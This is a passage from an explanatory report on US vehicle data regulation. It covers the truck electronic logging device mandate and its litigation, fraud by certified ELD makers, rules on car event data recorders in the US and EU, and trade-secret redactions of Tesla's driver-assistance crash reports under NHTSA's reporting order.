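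Warrantless searches in such an industry are lawful only if the government has a substantial interest, the searches are necessary to the regulatory scheme, and the rules provide an adequate substitute for a warrant. Highway safety was a substantial interest, and the court thought the widespread falsification of paper logs made warrantless inspection necessary. As a substitute for a warrant, the regulations gave drivers notice that officials could inspect the data, and they allowed an officer to look at the log but not to search the rest of the truck. The FMCSA had also issued a memorandum limiting the use of the records to enforcing the hours rules.

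The main question was whether an electronic log differed in kind from a paper one. The court reasoned that the search took place when an officer read the log, not when the device made it. Officers had been reading drivers' logs for generations, and the court did not think a more accurate log made the practice less reasonable. The judges did not decide whether the mandate itself was a search or a seizure, because they would have upheld it either way.

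This reasoning is persuasive for the device the FMCSA required. It would be weaker for one that tracked a truck continuously to within a few feet, since no paper log ever held that information. The judges stressed that the agency had deliberately limited what the device recorded. The hourly entries and rounded locations, originally concessions to drivers, helped the government win the case.

OOIDA's president, Jim Johnston, said the association was "disappointed" and would look for ways to continue, as reported in FleetOwner's *Court gives ELD rule the green light* (2016). It asked the Supreme Court to take the case, and the Court declined in June 2017. The refusal left the judgment and the December deadline in place, though it was not a ruling on the merits.

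### What happened to compliance and crashes

The FMCSA had predicted that the mandate would prevent 1,844 crashes and 562 injuries and save 26 lives a year. It had little direct evidence for this. One study covered 8,545 roadside inspections at five carriers that had used electronic monitoring for at least a year. The agency then used a model, based on 9.7 million roadside interventions between 2005 and 2009, to estimate how many crashes a given fall in violations would prevent.

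The forecast relied on five carriers, which may not have been typical of the thousands of small firms that resisted until the deadline. It also estimated the drop in crashes from the drop in violations, a method that works only if drivers do not start taking other risks instead.

Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2021), in *Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring*, found signs that they did. They used the results of four million roadside inspections and every crash that met the federal criteria for recording, from the start of 2017 to early September 2018. Their control group was eight large carriers that had installed the devices years earlier, so the deadline should have changed little for them. If violations or crashes at small carriers changed differently from those at the large carriers after December 2017, the mandate was a likely reason.

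The rule clearly improved compliance with the hours limits. Carriers with a single truck had 43 per cent fewer hours violations after the mandate, according to the University of Arkansas' summary, *New research questions benefits of federally mandated truck monitoring devices*. But their violations for unsafe driving, such as speeding, following too closely and changing lanes frequently, rose by 26 per cent. Crashes among small carriers did not fall and may have increased.

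The researchers' explanation is "offense displacement", a criminology term for people breaking one rule when they are prevented from breaking another. A driver who can no longer hide an extra hour has to cover the same miles in less time. Earlier research had found only a fairly limited link between fatigue and fatal truck accidents, and a much stronger one between unsafe driving and fatal crashes, so replacing hours violations with unsafe driving could easily lead to more deaths.

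The design of the device may have contributed. Unlike a tachograph, it does not log speed. An inspector could work out an average speed from the hourly mileage, but the use restriction that protects drivers' privacy appears to stop officials from using the log to enforce a speed limit. The restriction may therefore have made roads somewhat less safe.

The study's finding on compliance is stronger than its finding on crashes. It covers only eight and a half months after the deadline, and full enforcement did not begin until April 2018. Eight large companies are also an imperfect comparison for owner-drivers. If freight rates or demand affected small carriers differently that year, that could explain some of the extra speeding. The 1,844 crashes that the FMCSA predicted the rule would prevent are a small share of all truck crashes, so a study this short might have missed a benefit of that size.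 A much larger benefit is hard to believe given the study's results.

The government has not produced convincing evidence to the contrary. FreightWaves' *Federal law designed to make trucking safer may have aggravated worst issues* reports that officials cannot confirm whether the mandate has made roads safer. According to the Arkansas summary, small carriers still broke the hours rules more often than the large carriers in the control group, so the devices had not made cheating impossible.

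### Falsified devices

The drivers' lawyers had warned in 2016 that manual entries would allow cheating. Some of the worst cheating turned out to involve the companies that sold the devices. Manufacturers certify that their own products meet the federal specification, and the FMCSA then adds them to a public list that carriers choose from. Critics questioned this arrangement before the mandate took effect.

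On November 12, 2026 the FMCSA removed 133 electronic logging devices from its certified list, the most it had ever removed at once. It revoked 121, and the providers withdrew the other 12. *FMCSA Removes 100-plus ELDs From its Certified Device List* (Lockridge, 2026) reports that some providers had allegedly let carriers call a support line to erase driving time and create false rest periods while trucks were on the road. Others had uploaded falsified logs during roadside inspections. Some logs showed trucks travelling at up to 130 miles an hour. Overstating the speed made a trip look shorter, since 650 miles takes ten hours at 65 miles an hour but only five at 130.

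The 2015 rule required devices to preserve the original record even when someone edited it, and the court treated this as an important protection for drivers. The requirement works against a dispatcher or driver who tries to change a log, but not if the software company is willing to change the log for them.

Carriers have 60 days to replace revoked devices, after which inspectors may order their drivers off the road (FleetOwner, *FMCSA removes 121 electronic logging devices from registered ELD list*, 2026). This penalises honest carriers that picked a bad product from the government's own list. *The Hidden Problem Behind FMCSA's ELD Revocations* (Wilkens, 2026) reports that researchers at a freight industry association believe dozens of listed devices may run on the same software. A carrier could therefore replace a revoked device with one that has the same defect under another name.

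OOIDA and the American Trucking Associations, formerly opponents, both supported the removals (Guthrie, 2026, *ATA, OOIDA back FMCSA ELD removals*). Honest owner-drivers who now have to use the devices lose business to anyone who can buy a fake one. Large carriers had made the same complaint about paper logs.

The American Trucking Associations also wants independent bodies to certify devices and to keep checking them as the software changes. In support, FleetOwner's *ATA unveils roadmap to strengthen ELD integrity and combat fraud* (2026) cites a forthcoming report from the Commercial Vehicle Safety Alliance, an association of inspectors and industry representatives, in which fleets cited for tampering had a 56 per cent higher crash rate. This does not prove that falsified logs cause crashes, because a company willing to fake its records may also neglect its brakes, but it suggests that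 inspectors who find a doctored log have good reason to check the rest of the fleet.

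## Crash recorders in cars and who controls the data

The recorder in a car keeps only a few seconds of data around a crash, unlike the device truck drivers fought, which logs their whole working day. Car makers began installing crash recorders before any regulator told them to. By 2017 almost every new car in the United States had one, although federal law has never required it. The main dispute has been over who may read the data.

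### What the recorder keeps

An event data recorder is usually part of the module that controls a car's airbags. The car already measures its speed, braking and seat belt use for other purposes, so a maker can add recording with some extra memory and backup power. According to NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2006), the recorder continuously writes new readings over old ones in temporary memory while the car is running, so this rolling buffer always holds the last few seconds.

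A crash recorder saves the readings in its temporary buffer only when an impact is hard enough. Under the federal standard, that means a change in speed of at least 8 km/h (5 mph) within 150 milliseconds, or the firing of an airbag. The recorder then copies the buffer into permanent memory and adds readings from the crash itself. Capacitors, which store a small electric charge, keep it running if the crash cuts off the battery. If an airbag fires, the recorder locks the file so that nothing can overwrite it. After a milder impact, the file stays only until a new one replaces it.

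The standard divides the measurements into a compulsory group and a group that makers may leave out:

| Subject | Every recorder must capture | Covered only if the maker records it |
|---|---|---|
| Before the crash | Speed, accelerator or throttle position, brake on or off | Steering, engine speed, anti-lock brakes, stability control |
| During the crash | Change in forward speed, its maximum and how long that took | Acceleration, sideways change in speed |
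| Restraints | Driver's seat belt, timing of the front airbags | Front passenger's seat belt |

The standard does not cover sound or video, and it does not require the recorder to store the car's location or identification number.

### A standard without a mandate

NHTSA's crash investigators first used recorder data in 1991, with help from General Motors, and had collected data from about 40 recorders by 1997. Two private citizens then petitioned the agency to make recorders compulsory. It turned them down in 1998 and 1999 because the industry was already moving toward installing them. In 2001 Ricardo Martinez, a former head of NHTSA who now ran a company called Safety Intelligence Systems, asked the agency to require recorders and to standardise their data. It took up only the request to standardise the data.

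In July 2003 a car drove into a farmers' market in Santa Monica, California, killing several people. Investigators could not establish exactly what the driver had done with the controls, and the NTSB recommended recorders in all new cars. NHTSA asked it to reconsider, arguing that the main problem was the lack of a common standard. About 64 per cent of model year 2005 cars had some recording ability, but each maker had designed its own system. Only GM and Toyota captured pre-crash data that investigators could download with a commercially available tool.

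NHTSA's August 2006 rule, 49 CFR Part 563, did not require automakers to install recorders. Any recorder they did install had to capture 15 data fields in a common format, and its data had to survive the front and side crash tests that cars already underwent. The owner's manual had to disclose the device. The consumer group Public Citizen and the NTSB had also wanted the data to survive fire or immersion, but NHTSA did not require this because it had done no research on such a requirement and thought it might be costly.

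GM, Ford and Public Citizen argued for a mandate. They warned that if the rule applied only to cars with recorders, some makers would remove the recorders to avoid it. Subaru's response supported this warning: it said it would probably remove all data recording rather than risk breaking the rule as proposed. GM also had little to lose, since it already fitted recorders and a mandate would have made its rivals do the same. DaimlerChrysler and Toyota preferred a voluntary approach.

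NHTSA responded by making the standard easier to meet. It cut the required data fields from 18 to 15 and the pre-crash recording from eight seconds to five, and it allowed acceleration readings to be off by 5 per cent instead of 1 per cent. It also delayed the deadline from 2008 to 2010, and later to September 2012. The agency estimated that compliance would cost at most 17 cents a car. Requiring recorders would have cost more for the cheapest models, which lacked the internal data network that a recorder needs.

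Makers also objected on trade secret grounds. NHTSA had proposed that they publish enough technical detail for any company to build a device to read the data. GM replied that this would expose proprietary information and make tampering easier. The final rule let makers keep control of their specifications, but required each to ensure, through a licence or otherwise, that a tool investigators could use to read the data was on sale within 90 days of a model's first sale.

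### The proposal of 2012

By model year 2010 about 92 per cent of new cars had some recording ability, more than the 85 per cent that NHTSA had predicted. NHTSA nevertheless proposed in December 2012 to make recorders mandatory, because it doubted that the remaining makers would add them voluntarily. Car makers supported the idea but did not want the requirement to be part of a federal motor vehicle safety standard, presumably because cars that violate one are subject to recall.

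The proposal drew more than 1,000 comments, over 950 of them from individuals, and most raised privacy. Many people believed the rule would make cars continuously record where they went and how their owners drove. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Event Data Recorders* (2019) corrected this mistake, but the agency withdrew the proposal anyway. By then 99.6 per cent of new cars from model year 2017 had recorders that met the standard, and the agency saw no reason to spend its limited resources on the rest. It said the comments had not influenced the decision. The figures make that believable, although the volume of opposition may have made the mandate less attractive.

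Jason Levine, director of the advocacy group Center for Auto Safety, called the withdrawal "especially problematic" because new safety technology made uniform crash data more necessary, according to Insurance Journal's *Safety Agency Pulls Obama Proposal to Require Event Data Recorders in Cars* (2019). However, the withdrawal did not affect uniformity, since Part 563 still applied to every recorder that carmakers installed. The 2012 proposal also would not have added any data fields for the new technology.

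The warning that a voluntary standard would drive recorders out of cars turned out to be wrong. But the standard did not necessarily cause their spread, since makers were already adding recorders before 2006 and the airbag module made it cheap to do so. NHTSA's contribution was to make the data comparable from one car to another.

### Ownership as the answer to privacy

In 2006 NHTSA said it had no authority to decide who owned the data or whether the police could obtain it. For its own research, it asked owners for permission and removed the last six characters of the vehicle identification number before releasing anything. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, wanted the rule to say that the car's owner owned the data.

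In the summer of 2006, five states had their own rules on crash recorders, according to Work Truck's *NHTSA Rule to Regulate Black Box Devices* (2006). For cars built from July 2004, California's Vehicle Code generally prevents others from downloading the data without the registered owner's consent or a court order, with exceptions for safety research and repairs. Several large carmakers worried that they would have to follow different rules in each state.

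Congress adopted much the same approach nationally in the Driver Privacy Act of 2015. The data in a crash recorder belong to the car's owner or, if the car is leased, to the lessee. Nobody else may retrieve them except in these cases:

- A court or an administrative authority authorises it.
- The owner or lessee consents, which can include signing up for a subscription service that describes how it will use the data.
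- Federal safety investigators need the data, or someone needs them for traffic safety research. In either case they must generally keep the owner's identity and the vehicle number confidential.
- The data are needed for an emergency medical response to a crash.

This protects owners more from insurers and repair shops than from opponents in court. A rule stops the FAA from using a cockpit voice recording to take away a pilot's licence. Drivers have no equivalent protection, so once a judge orders access, their recorded speed can be used as evidence against them.

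Whether police need a warrant to download a crash recorder has depended on where the crash happened. In *People v. Diaz* (2013), a California appeal court allowed a download without one, reasoning that a driver has no privacy interest in her speed on a public road. A Florida appeal court disagreed in *State v. Worsham* (2017) and excluded the data. With a warrant, police can download the data even though it belongs to the car's owner.

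Owning the data also does not make it easy to read, because owners need the commercial tool or someone who has it. Little prevents other people from using the tool either. A group within the IEEE, an engineers' professional body, complained to NHTSA that someone with access to the car's diagnostic port could copy or delete the record after a crash, and asked for encrypted keys to lock it. NHTSA declined because the request went beyond the rule it was then amending. The Act also covers only the crash recorder, so it does not govern the location and driving data that a connected car may send to its maker.

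### The European Union's compulsory recorder

The European Union requires crash recorders in new vehicles, a mandate that NHTSA abandoned. According to NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2024), new types of cars and vans in Europe have needed a recorder since July 2022, and all new cars and vans since July 2024. Owners cannot switch the recorders off.

EU Regulation 2019/2144 protects privacy mainly through requirements for the recorder's design. The recorder must work as a closed loop, overwriting old data, and must anonymise the data it stores and protect it against manipulation. It can identify the type and version of the car, which researchers need, but must not store the last four digits of the vehicle identification number or anything else that would identify the individual car or its owner. National authorities may obtain the data only for accident research and analysis, including the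 approval of vehicle systems.

Leaving identifying digits out of the recording is safer than NHTSA's practice of removing them later, since nobody can leak a number that the device never stored. It does much less for a driver at the scene of a crash, because a police officer who takes a recorder from a wrecked car knows whose car it is. That driver has to rely on the limits on how the data may be used, and on how national courts interpret them.

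### From five seconds to 20

The law that contained the Driver Privacy Act also required NHTSA to study how much time before a crash a recorder should cover, and then to set the period by regulation. The agency commissioned researchers at Virginia Tech, who first examined recorder files from real crashes and found that five seconds of data often missed the start of the driver's response. The start of steering was missing in 80 per cent of rear-end crashes, 64 per cent of intersection crashes and 88 per cent of crashes in which a car left the road.

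Recorders that saved only five seconds of data could not show how much more was needed, so the researchers used two earlier studies that had fitted instruments to volunteers' cars and followed their everyday driving. They concluded that 20 seconds would cover the driver's actions in 90 per cent of cases. Much of that time was needed for intersections, which take a long time to approach and cross. Without them, 12.3 seconds would have been enough.

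In December 2024 NHTSA extended the pre-crash recording period from five seconds to 20 and raised the sampling rate from two readings a second to ten. Each affected data field will have 201 readings instead of 11. The agency wanted the higher rate because a recorder that takes a reading every half second may miss a driver stamping on the accelerator by mistake for a quarter of a second.

SAE International, an engineers' association, argued that the study had measured how long drivers' actions last, not what investigators need to explain a crash. It said that extra seconds would nearly always show a car travelling steadily, and that few of the crash files contained steering data. The steering percentages deserve some caution for that reason. GM, which had already moved to eight seconds voluntarily, considered that more than enough. By the study's figures, eight seconds would cover most cases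 of a car drifting out of its lane, but a typical intersection manoeuvre takes 12 to 15 seconds.

NHTSA first estimated that the extra memory would cost $0.003 a car and assumed that makers would need only minor software changes. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the makers' trade association, estimated $5.40 a car, plus $8.4 million in development and testing for each maker. NHTSA then accepted that some recorders would need new hardware and raised its estimate to between $0.87 and $2.20 a car, or up to $33.5 million a year for the industry, but it could not quantify the safety benefit.

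SAE and the Alliance also raised privacy concerns. SAE said that NHTSA had cut the originally proposed recording time from eight seconds to five partly to protect drivers, though NHTSA attributes the choice to the risk of overloading the recorder's processor. NHTSA answered that the recorder stores nothing that identifies a person and that the 2015 Act protects the data. That is true but incomplete, because NHTSA itself promoted the longer record as a way to show that a driver had run a red light, which also makes the record more useful to anyone suing or prosecuting the driver.

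### What makers can still refuse

The 2024 rule gave most manufacturers until September 2027 to comply. Several commenters had warned that some manufacturers might switch their recorders off if they could not redesign them in time. NHTSA said it did not share this concern and declined to phase in the requirements.

The Alliance, SAE and FCA (the American arm of the car maker Stellantis) petitioned NHTSA to reconsider the longer recording requirement. The Alliance said that where a redesign was not feasible, makers could disable the recorder until a new one was ready. In *Event Data Recorders* (2026), published that May, NHTSA agreed to a delay, citing the same risk it had dismissed 17 months earlier. The requirement will apply to 25 per cent of each maker's recorder-equipped cars built from September 1, 2028, 50 per cent from September 2029, 75 per cent from September 2030 and all from September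 2031. Small makers have until 2032. The agency estimated that the delay would save the industry between $35.5 million and $89.8 million.

Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, objected that more than 99 per cent of cars already had recorders and that the changes were minor. It also pointed out that full compliance would come more than a decade after the deadline Congress had set for the rule. NHTSA's own estimate of at most $2.20 a car gives the group's argument about cost some force. But the agency could not legally stop a maker from disabling its recorders. Under a mandate, makers could still have asked for more time but could not have threatened to stop recording.

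The voluntary standard, Part 563, also lets makers decide whether to record data from much of the newest equipment. Some record whether automatic emergency braking or lane-keeping assistance was active. The NTSB told the agency that investigators need such data to understand crashes involving driver assistance. The international standard behind the European rule lists 23 compulsory fields for the period before a crash, compared with three in the American table. Its minimum recording period is still five seconds, however, so a European record covers more of the car's systems but less of the time before the crash than an American one.

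The American standard does not cover every crash. Hitting a pedestrian may not slow a car enough to trigger the recorder, so the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, suggested that automatic emergency braking should also make the recorder save its data. Another commenter noted that the standard leaves out some electric cars because it excludes vehicles that weigh more than 5,500 pounds unloaded. NHTSA said that both issues were outside the scope of the 2024 rule and that it might consider them later.

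## Trade secret claims over crash reports

Car makers kept the workings of their crash recorders private by licensing a tool that reads the data, so NHTSA never had to hold the technical details. It does hold the accounts that companies must send it after crashes involving driver assistance or self-driving systems. Companies that want to keep these accounts from Freedom of Information Act requesters rely on Exemption 4, which protects trade secrets and confidential business information. Since 1974 the courts have redefined "confidential" more than once, mostly in companies' favour. Partly as a result, the public record of most driver assistance crashes does not explain what happened.

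### How the test for secrecy changed

The exemption covers trade secrets, and it also covers commercial or financial information that an agency obtains from someone else and that is "privileged or confidential". Most disputes are about the meaning of "confidential", which Congress did not define.

The federal appeals court in Washington defined confidential commercial information in *National Parks and Conservation Association v. Morton* (1974), after a conservation group asked for the financial records of companies that ran concessions in national parks. Information was confidential if its release would probably make it harder for the government to obtain necessary information in future, or would substantially harm the supplier's competitive position. A company's preference for privacy was not enough. The court also saw little danger that disclosure would stop companies from providing information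 when the law required them to do so.

The same court made an exception for volunteered information in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1992). After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which collected and analysed reports of safety problems at their plants. It gave copies to the regulator on condition that they stayed unpublished without its consent. Critical Mass, a campaign group linked to Ralph Nader's Public Citizen, asked for the reports and lost. The court kept the 1974 test for information that the government compels, but for anything a company volunteers it asked only whether the company would customarily withhold it from the public.

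The exception protected the candour of the operators' reports, but the regulator could have ordered the operators to hand them over. The campaigners argued that an agency and an industry could therefore keep records secret by leaving the arrangement voluntary. The majority replied that the Act does not oblige agencies to use their powers to make as much information public as possible. Congress gave similar protection by statute to airline data submitted voluntarily.

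Companies could still win confidentiality under the stricter test for compulsory data. In 2007 NHTSA's *Confidential Business Information* granted confidential treatment under Exemption 4 to several categories of the early warning data that vehicle makers must file, including some production numbers.

The Supreme Court then rejected the 1974 test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). The *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each store took in food stamp payments. Lower courts ordered disclosure because the evidence of substantial competitive harm was weak. The Supreme Court found that the statute's text does not require such harm. It held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy.

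The justices did not decide whether information loses its protection if the government gives no assurance of confidentiality. Federal trial judges in Washington have since repeatedly held that it does not. Justice Breyer, in a partial dissent that two colleagues joined, would still have required genuine harm to the owner's business, a milder test than the earlier one.

The 1974 test was based on what would happen if the government released the information. The 2019 test is based mainly on the company's own habits, so a company that never publishes anything has a stronger claim than a more open competitor with the same kind of data.

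Congress had already restored part of the old inquiry in 2016, when it amended the Act to let an agency withhold a record only if it reasonably foresees that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if another law forbids disclosure. The amendment did not apply to the *Argus Leader*'s request, made in 2011. In *Seife v. Food and Drug Administration* (2022), the federal appeals court in New York held that the interest protected by Exemption 4 is the supplier's commercial or financial interest. An agency must therefore show some likely harm to the company, although the harm need not be as great as the 1974 test demanded.

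### An order to report crashes

NHTSA issued its crash reporting order, *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021), two years after the *Argus Leader* decision. Companies named in the order must report certain crashes on public roads if a Level 2 driver assistance system or an automated driving system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. A Level 2 system can steer and control speed at the same time, but the driver must stay attentive. An automated driving system performs the whole driving task, at least under some conditions.

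A company must report a crash once it receives notice of it, even if it has not verified the facts. The notice can come from a lawsuit, a customer complaint or a news story. In 2021 companies had one day to report a serious crash, while less serious crashes of automated vehicles went into a monthly report.

NHTSA tried to settle most secrecy disputes in advance. It decided that only three fields on the form could contain confidential business information:

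- the version of the automated system
- whether the vehicle was within its operational design domain, meaning the roads and conditions for which the maker designed the system
- the narrative, a free-text account of the crash

NHTSA reasoned that police reports and public crash databases already made the rest of the information widely available. Citing *Argus Leader*, it told companies that it intended to publish those other fields and gave "no assurance" to the contrary. In that case, the Supreme Court had left open whether information is confidential only if the government promises to keep it secret. If such a promise is required, companies could not claim that NHTSA had made one.

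Companies can still ask for secrecy in the three fields. They tick a box beside each one and send the agency's lawyers a letter justifying the claim. In the narrative, they must put brackets around the words they want to hide. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), the version now in force, asks for these claims to be "narrowly tailored". But NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that a properly filed claim keeps the information out of the public database until the agency's chief counsel rules on it.

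### Tesla's redactions

Tesla files about 85 per cent of the reports on driver assistance, covering nearly 4,000 crashes. It has claimed confidentiality for the narrative in 99.9 per cent of them and for the other two fields in virtually all, according to Lambert's (2026) analysis for the electric vehicle news site Electrek, *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*. General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota sell similar features but redact essentially none of their narratives, which makes it hard to believe that every word of an ordinary crash description is commercially sensitive.

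Tesla's share of the reports does not show that its cars are more dangerous. Lambert believes drivers use its systems for more miles than any other maker's, and NHTSA does not collect mileage under the order. Tesla's cars also send data to the company, so it may learn of crashes that another maker would never hear about.

The redactions matter most when a crash is fatal. In September 2026, *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reported two fatal crashes in which Teslas had been stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla had redacted the reasons they were stationary. A month later, *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) described a New Jersey crash in which a Tesla crossed a highway median and killed a man. Tesla's report confirmed that the system was engaged, but the public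 again could not read the account of what happened.

Electrek has tried to fill some of these gaps by matching reports to local news coverage. The public version of a report still gives the city, month, type of road, vehicle and speed before the crash, and usually a time in UTC, which Electrek converts to local time and compares with the time the police gave. A match can show that driver assistance was in use in a crash that newspapers treated as an ordinary accident, but not what the system did or whether the driver had tried to take over.

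Tesla was also the only operator of automated vehicles to hide every crash narrative. Electrek noted that Waymo and Zoox, which run driverless taxis, gave full descriptions. In 2026, according to Electrek, Tesla refiled its reports on 17 crashes of its robotaxis in Austin, Texas, without the confidentiality claims.

The new text contained facts that nobody could have inferred from the other fields. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that a remote operator had been driving the car in two of the crashes. In one, the safety monitor in the car had asked for help, and the remote operator sped up, mounted a kerb and hit a metal fence. Without the narrative, a reader might well have blamed the software. The disclosure also weakens the general argument for secrecy, since Tesla evidently found it acceptable to publish 17 such accounts, though it did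 not publish those in its far more numerous driver assistance reports.

### The Washington Post's lawsuit

The *Washington Post* sued NHTSA in 2024 for its records on crashes involving driver assistance. Tesla asked the judge to keep the disputed information sealed, arguing that it could give competitors insight into its technology (CBT News' *Tesla tries to bury the truth about autopilot crashes*). The federal trial court in Washington ruled partly for each side on March 25, 2026. FOIA Advisor's *Court opinions* (2026), a digest of records cases, has the fullest published summary of the ruling.

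The court first considered whether the information was confidential. NHTSA cited the companies' requests for secrecy and its own decisions granting them. The judge thought these were evidence of how the companies treated the information but were not sufficient alone. Tesla had also filed its own evidence, which was enough to show that its system version and narrative were confidential. The agency had no comparable evidence for the other manufacturers, so it had not justified redacting theirs.

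The *Post* argued that Tesla drivers could already see individual pieces of this data on their phones or the car's touch screen. The judge did not accept that this made the collected data public. That seems right, since one driver's view of one car gives a competitor little idea of how the whole fleet performs.

The practice of other makers did not help the *Post* either. The court held that what counts is how the particular company customarily treats the information, whatever the rest of the industry does. This follows from the Supreme Court's 2019 test, but it has the awkward result that Tesla's claim is strong largely because Tesla has always made it. General Motors could hardly claim now that its crash narratives are confidential, because it has published them for years.

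NHTSA's own conduct strengthened Tesla's position. The agency had warned companies in 2021 that asking for confidentiality did not guarantee it. But it had "routinely" granted Tesla's requests, with few exceptions, and the judge found that Tesla had reasonably relied on this. For three fields on the form, years of approvals had much the same effect as a promise of secrecy, though the warning may still protect the public's access to the other fields.

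The second question was whether disclosure would cause foreseeable harm. The court required "genuine harm to the submitter's economic or business interests" that would discourage others from submitting similar information. According to *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (Mealey's, 2026), the judge found that releasing the version data and narratives would cause competitive harm, so NHTSA could withhold them.

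The agency had not shown the same for the field on operating conditions, and the factual dispute over harm remained open. The judge did not rule that the field must always be public. But knowing whether a car was where its maker intended the system to work gives a competitor very little help in building one. Perhaps a rival could combine thousands of such answers to work out the system's limits, but the information seems more obviously useful to researchers studying whether drivers often use the system in places it was not designed for.

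The argument that disclosure would discourage reporting is also weak here. Companies must file the reports and can face penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, so Tesla could not lawfully stop. The appeals court made the same point about compulsory records in 1974. A stronger argument is that a company expecting publication might write a shorter, more guarded narrative. The full narratives from Waymo and Zoox suggest that this is not inevitable, although nobody outside NHTSA can compare them with Tesla's unpublished ones.

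The court also left open whether NHTSA had properly withheld the exact location of each crash under a separate exemption for personal information. The judge considered the privacy interest slight, because the spreadsheets did not themselves identify anyone, and thought the *Post* had shown a real public interest. But the court wanted more information before weighing the two.

### Who loses access

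NHTSA reads the unredacted reports, so secrecy does not stop it from finding a defect or ordering an investigation, but it does hinder people who want to check the agency's work or do their own research. Consumer Reports (2026) told NHTSA that it recognised the need to protect genuine trade secrets, but that companies should rarely, if ever, be able to treat the details of a crash on a public road as confidential. The group also cited a survey in which 89 per cent of Americans thought self-driving companies should have to report collisions and other safety incidents to regulators. The survey is good evidence of support for the reporting duty, but it did not cover whether the reports should be published.

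State governments also see only the redacted crash narratives, unless they have reporting rules of their own. When NHTSA sought comments on the order in 2026, the transport departments of Texas and Virginia were among those raising concerns about the published data. NHTSA replied in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) that federal law barred it from giving confidential information to third parties, including states. It promised to keep reviewing whether it could release more.

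### Late reports

Secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to notice when a company reports badly. NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), a September letter to Tesla, opened an audit of reports that had arrived several months or more after the crashes they described, and listed more than 120 of them. NHTSA wrote that crash reports were critical to its own monitoring and to the public's ability to obtain safety information.

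The investigators asked when Tesla had first learned of each crash and what it meant by listing "Internal Data Process Review" as the source for some of them. Faulty communication modules in the cars might explain part of the delay. The investigators also asked about possible failures in Tesla's computer systems and requested a list of crashes that customers had reported to the company but it had not passed on. The dates in the public database could show a delay, but only the agency could require Tesla to explain it.

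Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024) covered material about a single crash report, and its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025) covered marked information in the company's initial response to the audit. An explanation of why a car failed to send data might reveal something about its design, so part of this claim may be justified.

Other makers can report late without breaking the rules, because the time limit starts only when they hear of a crash. Consumer Reports pointed to an NTSB investigation of two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise driver assistance. Ford received data from its cars to evaluate the system but had not set up the data collection to report crashes. It learned of a death in San Antonio two weeks later, from a social media post, and of a crash in Philadelphia a month later, when NTSB investigators contacted it. Consumer Reports wanted any company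 that can receive data from its cars to be required to find and report crashes. NHTSA kept its existing definition of notice, which it considered broad enough because it includes information from any source.

This gives carmakers a perverse incentive to collect less data. Tesla, which collects a lot of data from its cars, must report more crashes and attracts more criticism, while a maker that collects less can truthfully say it did not know about a crash. NHTSA acknowledges that its figures are not statistically representative for this reason.

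### A lighter duty from 2025

In April 2025 NHTSA amended the order to reduce the work it imposed, with effect from June 16. The main changes since the original version were:

| | June 2021 | Since June 16, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for serious crashes | One day | Five days |
| Driver assistance: what counts as serious | Death, hospital treatment, airbag deployment, harm to a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user, or a vehicle towed away | The same, except that a tow alone no longer counts |
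| Automated driving: what counts as serious | The same list, including a tow | The same list, including a tow |
| Lesser crashes of automated vehicles | Reported monthly | Reported monthly, but generally not if damage is $1,000 or less and another vehicle hit the automated one |

Companies no longer have to file a monthly report when they have nothing to disclose, and usually only one company has to report a given crash. They must update an earlier report only if they learn something materially new. Previously, they had to file an update within ten days of the most serious crashes, as NHTSA noted in its case for renewal. These changes reduce paperwork with little effect on safety.

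Dropping towing as a reporting trigger for driver assistance crashes is harder to defend. Such a crash can wreck a car without setting off an airbag or sending anyone to hospital, and NHTSA will no longer learn of it through the order. The agency kept the trigger for automated vehicles because their software does all the driving, so a crash is more likely to reveal something about the software. It also argued, about minor collisions generally, that severe crashes give investigators more to act on. But a system's mistake is no less informative when the occupants happen to escape serious injury. Tesla probably gained most from the change, since it files most of the driver assistance reports.

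The order also needs periodic approval from the White House budget office under the paperwork rules. In May 2026 NHTSA asked for three more years. It estimated that companies would spend 19,208 hours a year on the reports, down from 31,319 under the previous approval. Dropping some tasks accounted for 5,639 hours of the reduction, and simpler reporting and revised estimates accounted for the rest.

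The new figure is based on 9,574 reports and updates a year at about two hours each, with half of that time spent by an engineer and the rest divided among managers and a lawyer. That is roughly 180 hours a year for each of the 106 companies now named in the order, or about ten full-time employees across the industry. Some commenters thought the estimate was wrong, and complex crashes surely take longer than two hours. But even a burden several times higher would be small compared with the cost of developing these systems, so the serious objection to the order seems to be about disclosure.

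NHTSA received 14 comments on its plan, four of them from one person, and most supported renewal. It rejected requests to remove driver assistance from the order and requests to expand it. Near-miss reports would add to the reporting burden. Mileage figures would let people compare companies, but NHTSA considers the order an early warning system and did not design it for comparisons. The agency also declined to require independent checks of the reports, partly because checking would delay them. It plans to turn the order into a regulation, which will give companies and their critics another chance to argue over the terms.

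### Waymo and the California records

Waymo is willing to publish crash narratives, but not everything it tells regulators. To carry passengers without a driver in California, it had to explain its safety practices in an application to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). Someone requested the application under the California Public Records Act. California later exempted AI developers' incident reports from that law.

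The DMV let Waymo redact the documents before the department released them. When the requester challenged the redactions, the DMV told Waymo that it would need a court order to keep the text secret. Waymo sued in January 2022. The disputed material covered how its cars handle certain driving conditions, when they hand control to a human, how the company supports its fleet remotely, and how it analyses collisions. Waymo argued that rivals could use this work without paying for it, and that disclosure would make companies less frank with regulators.

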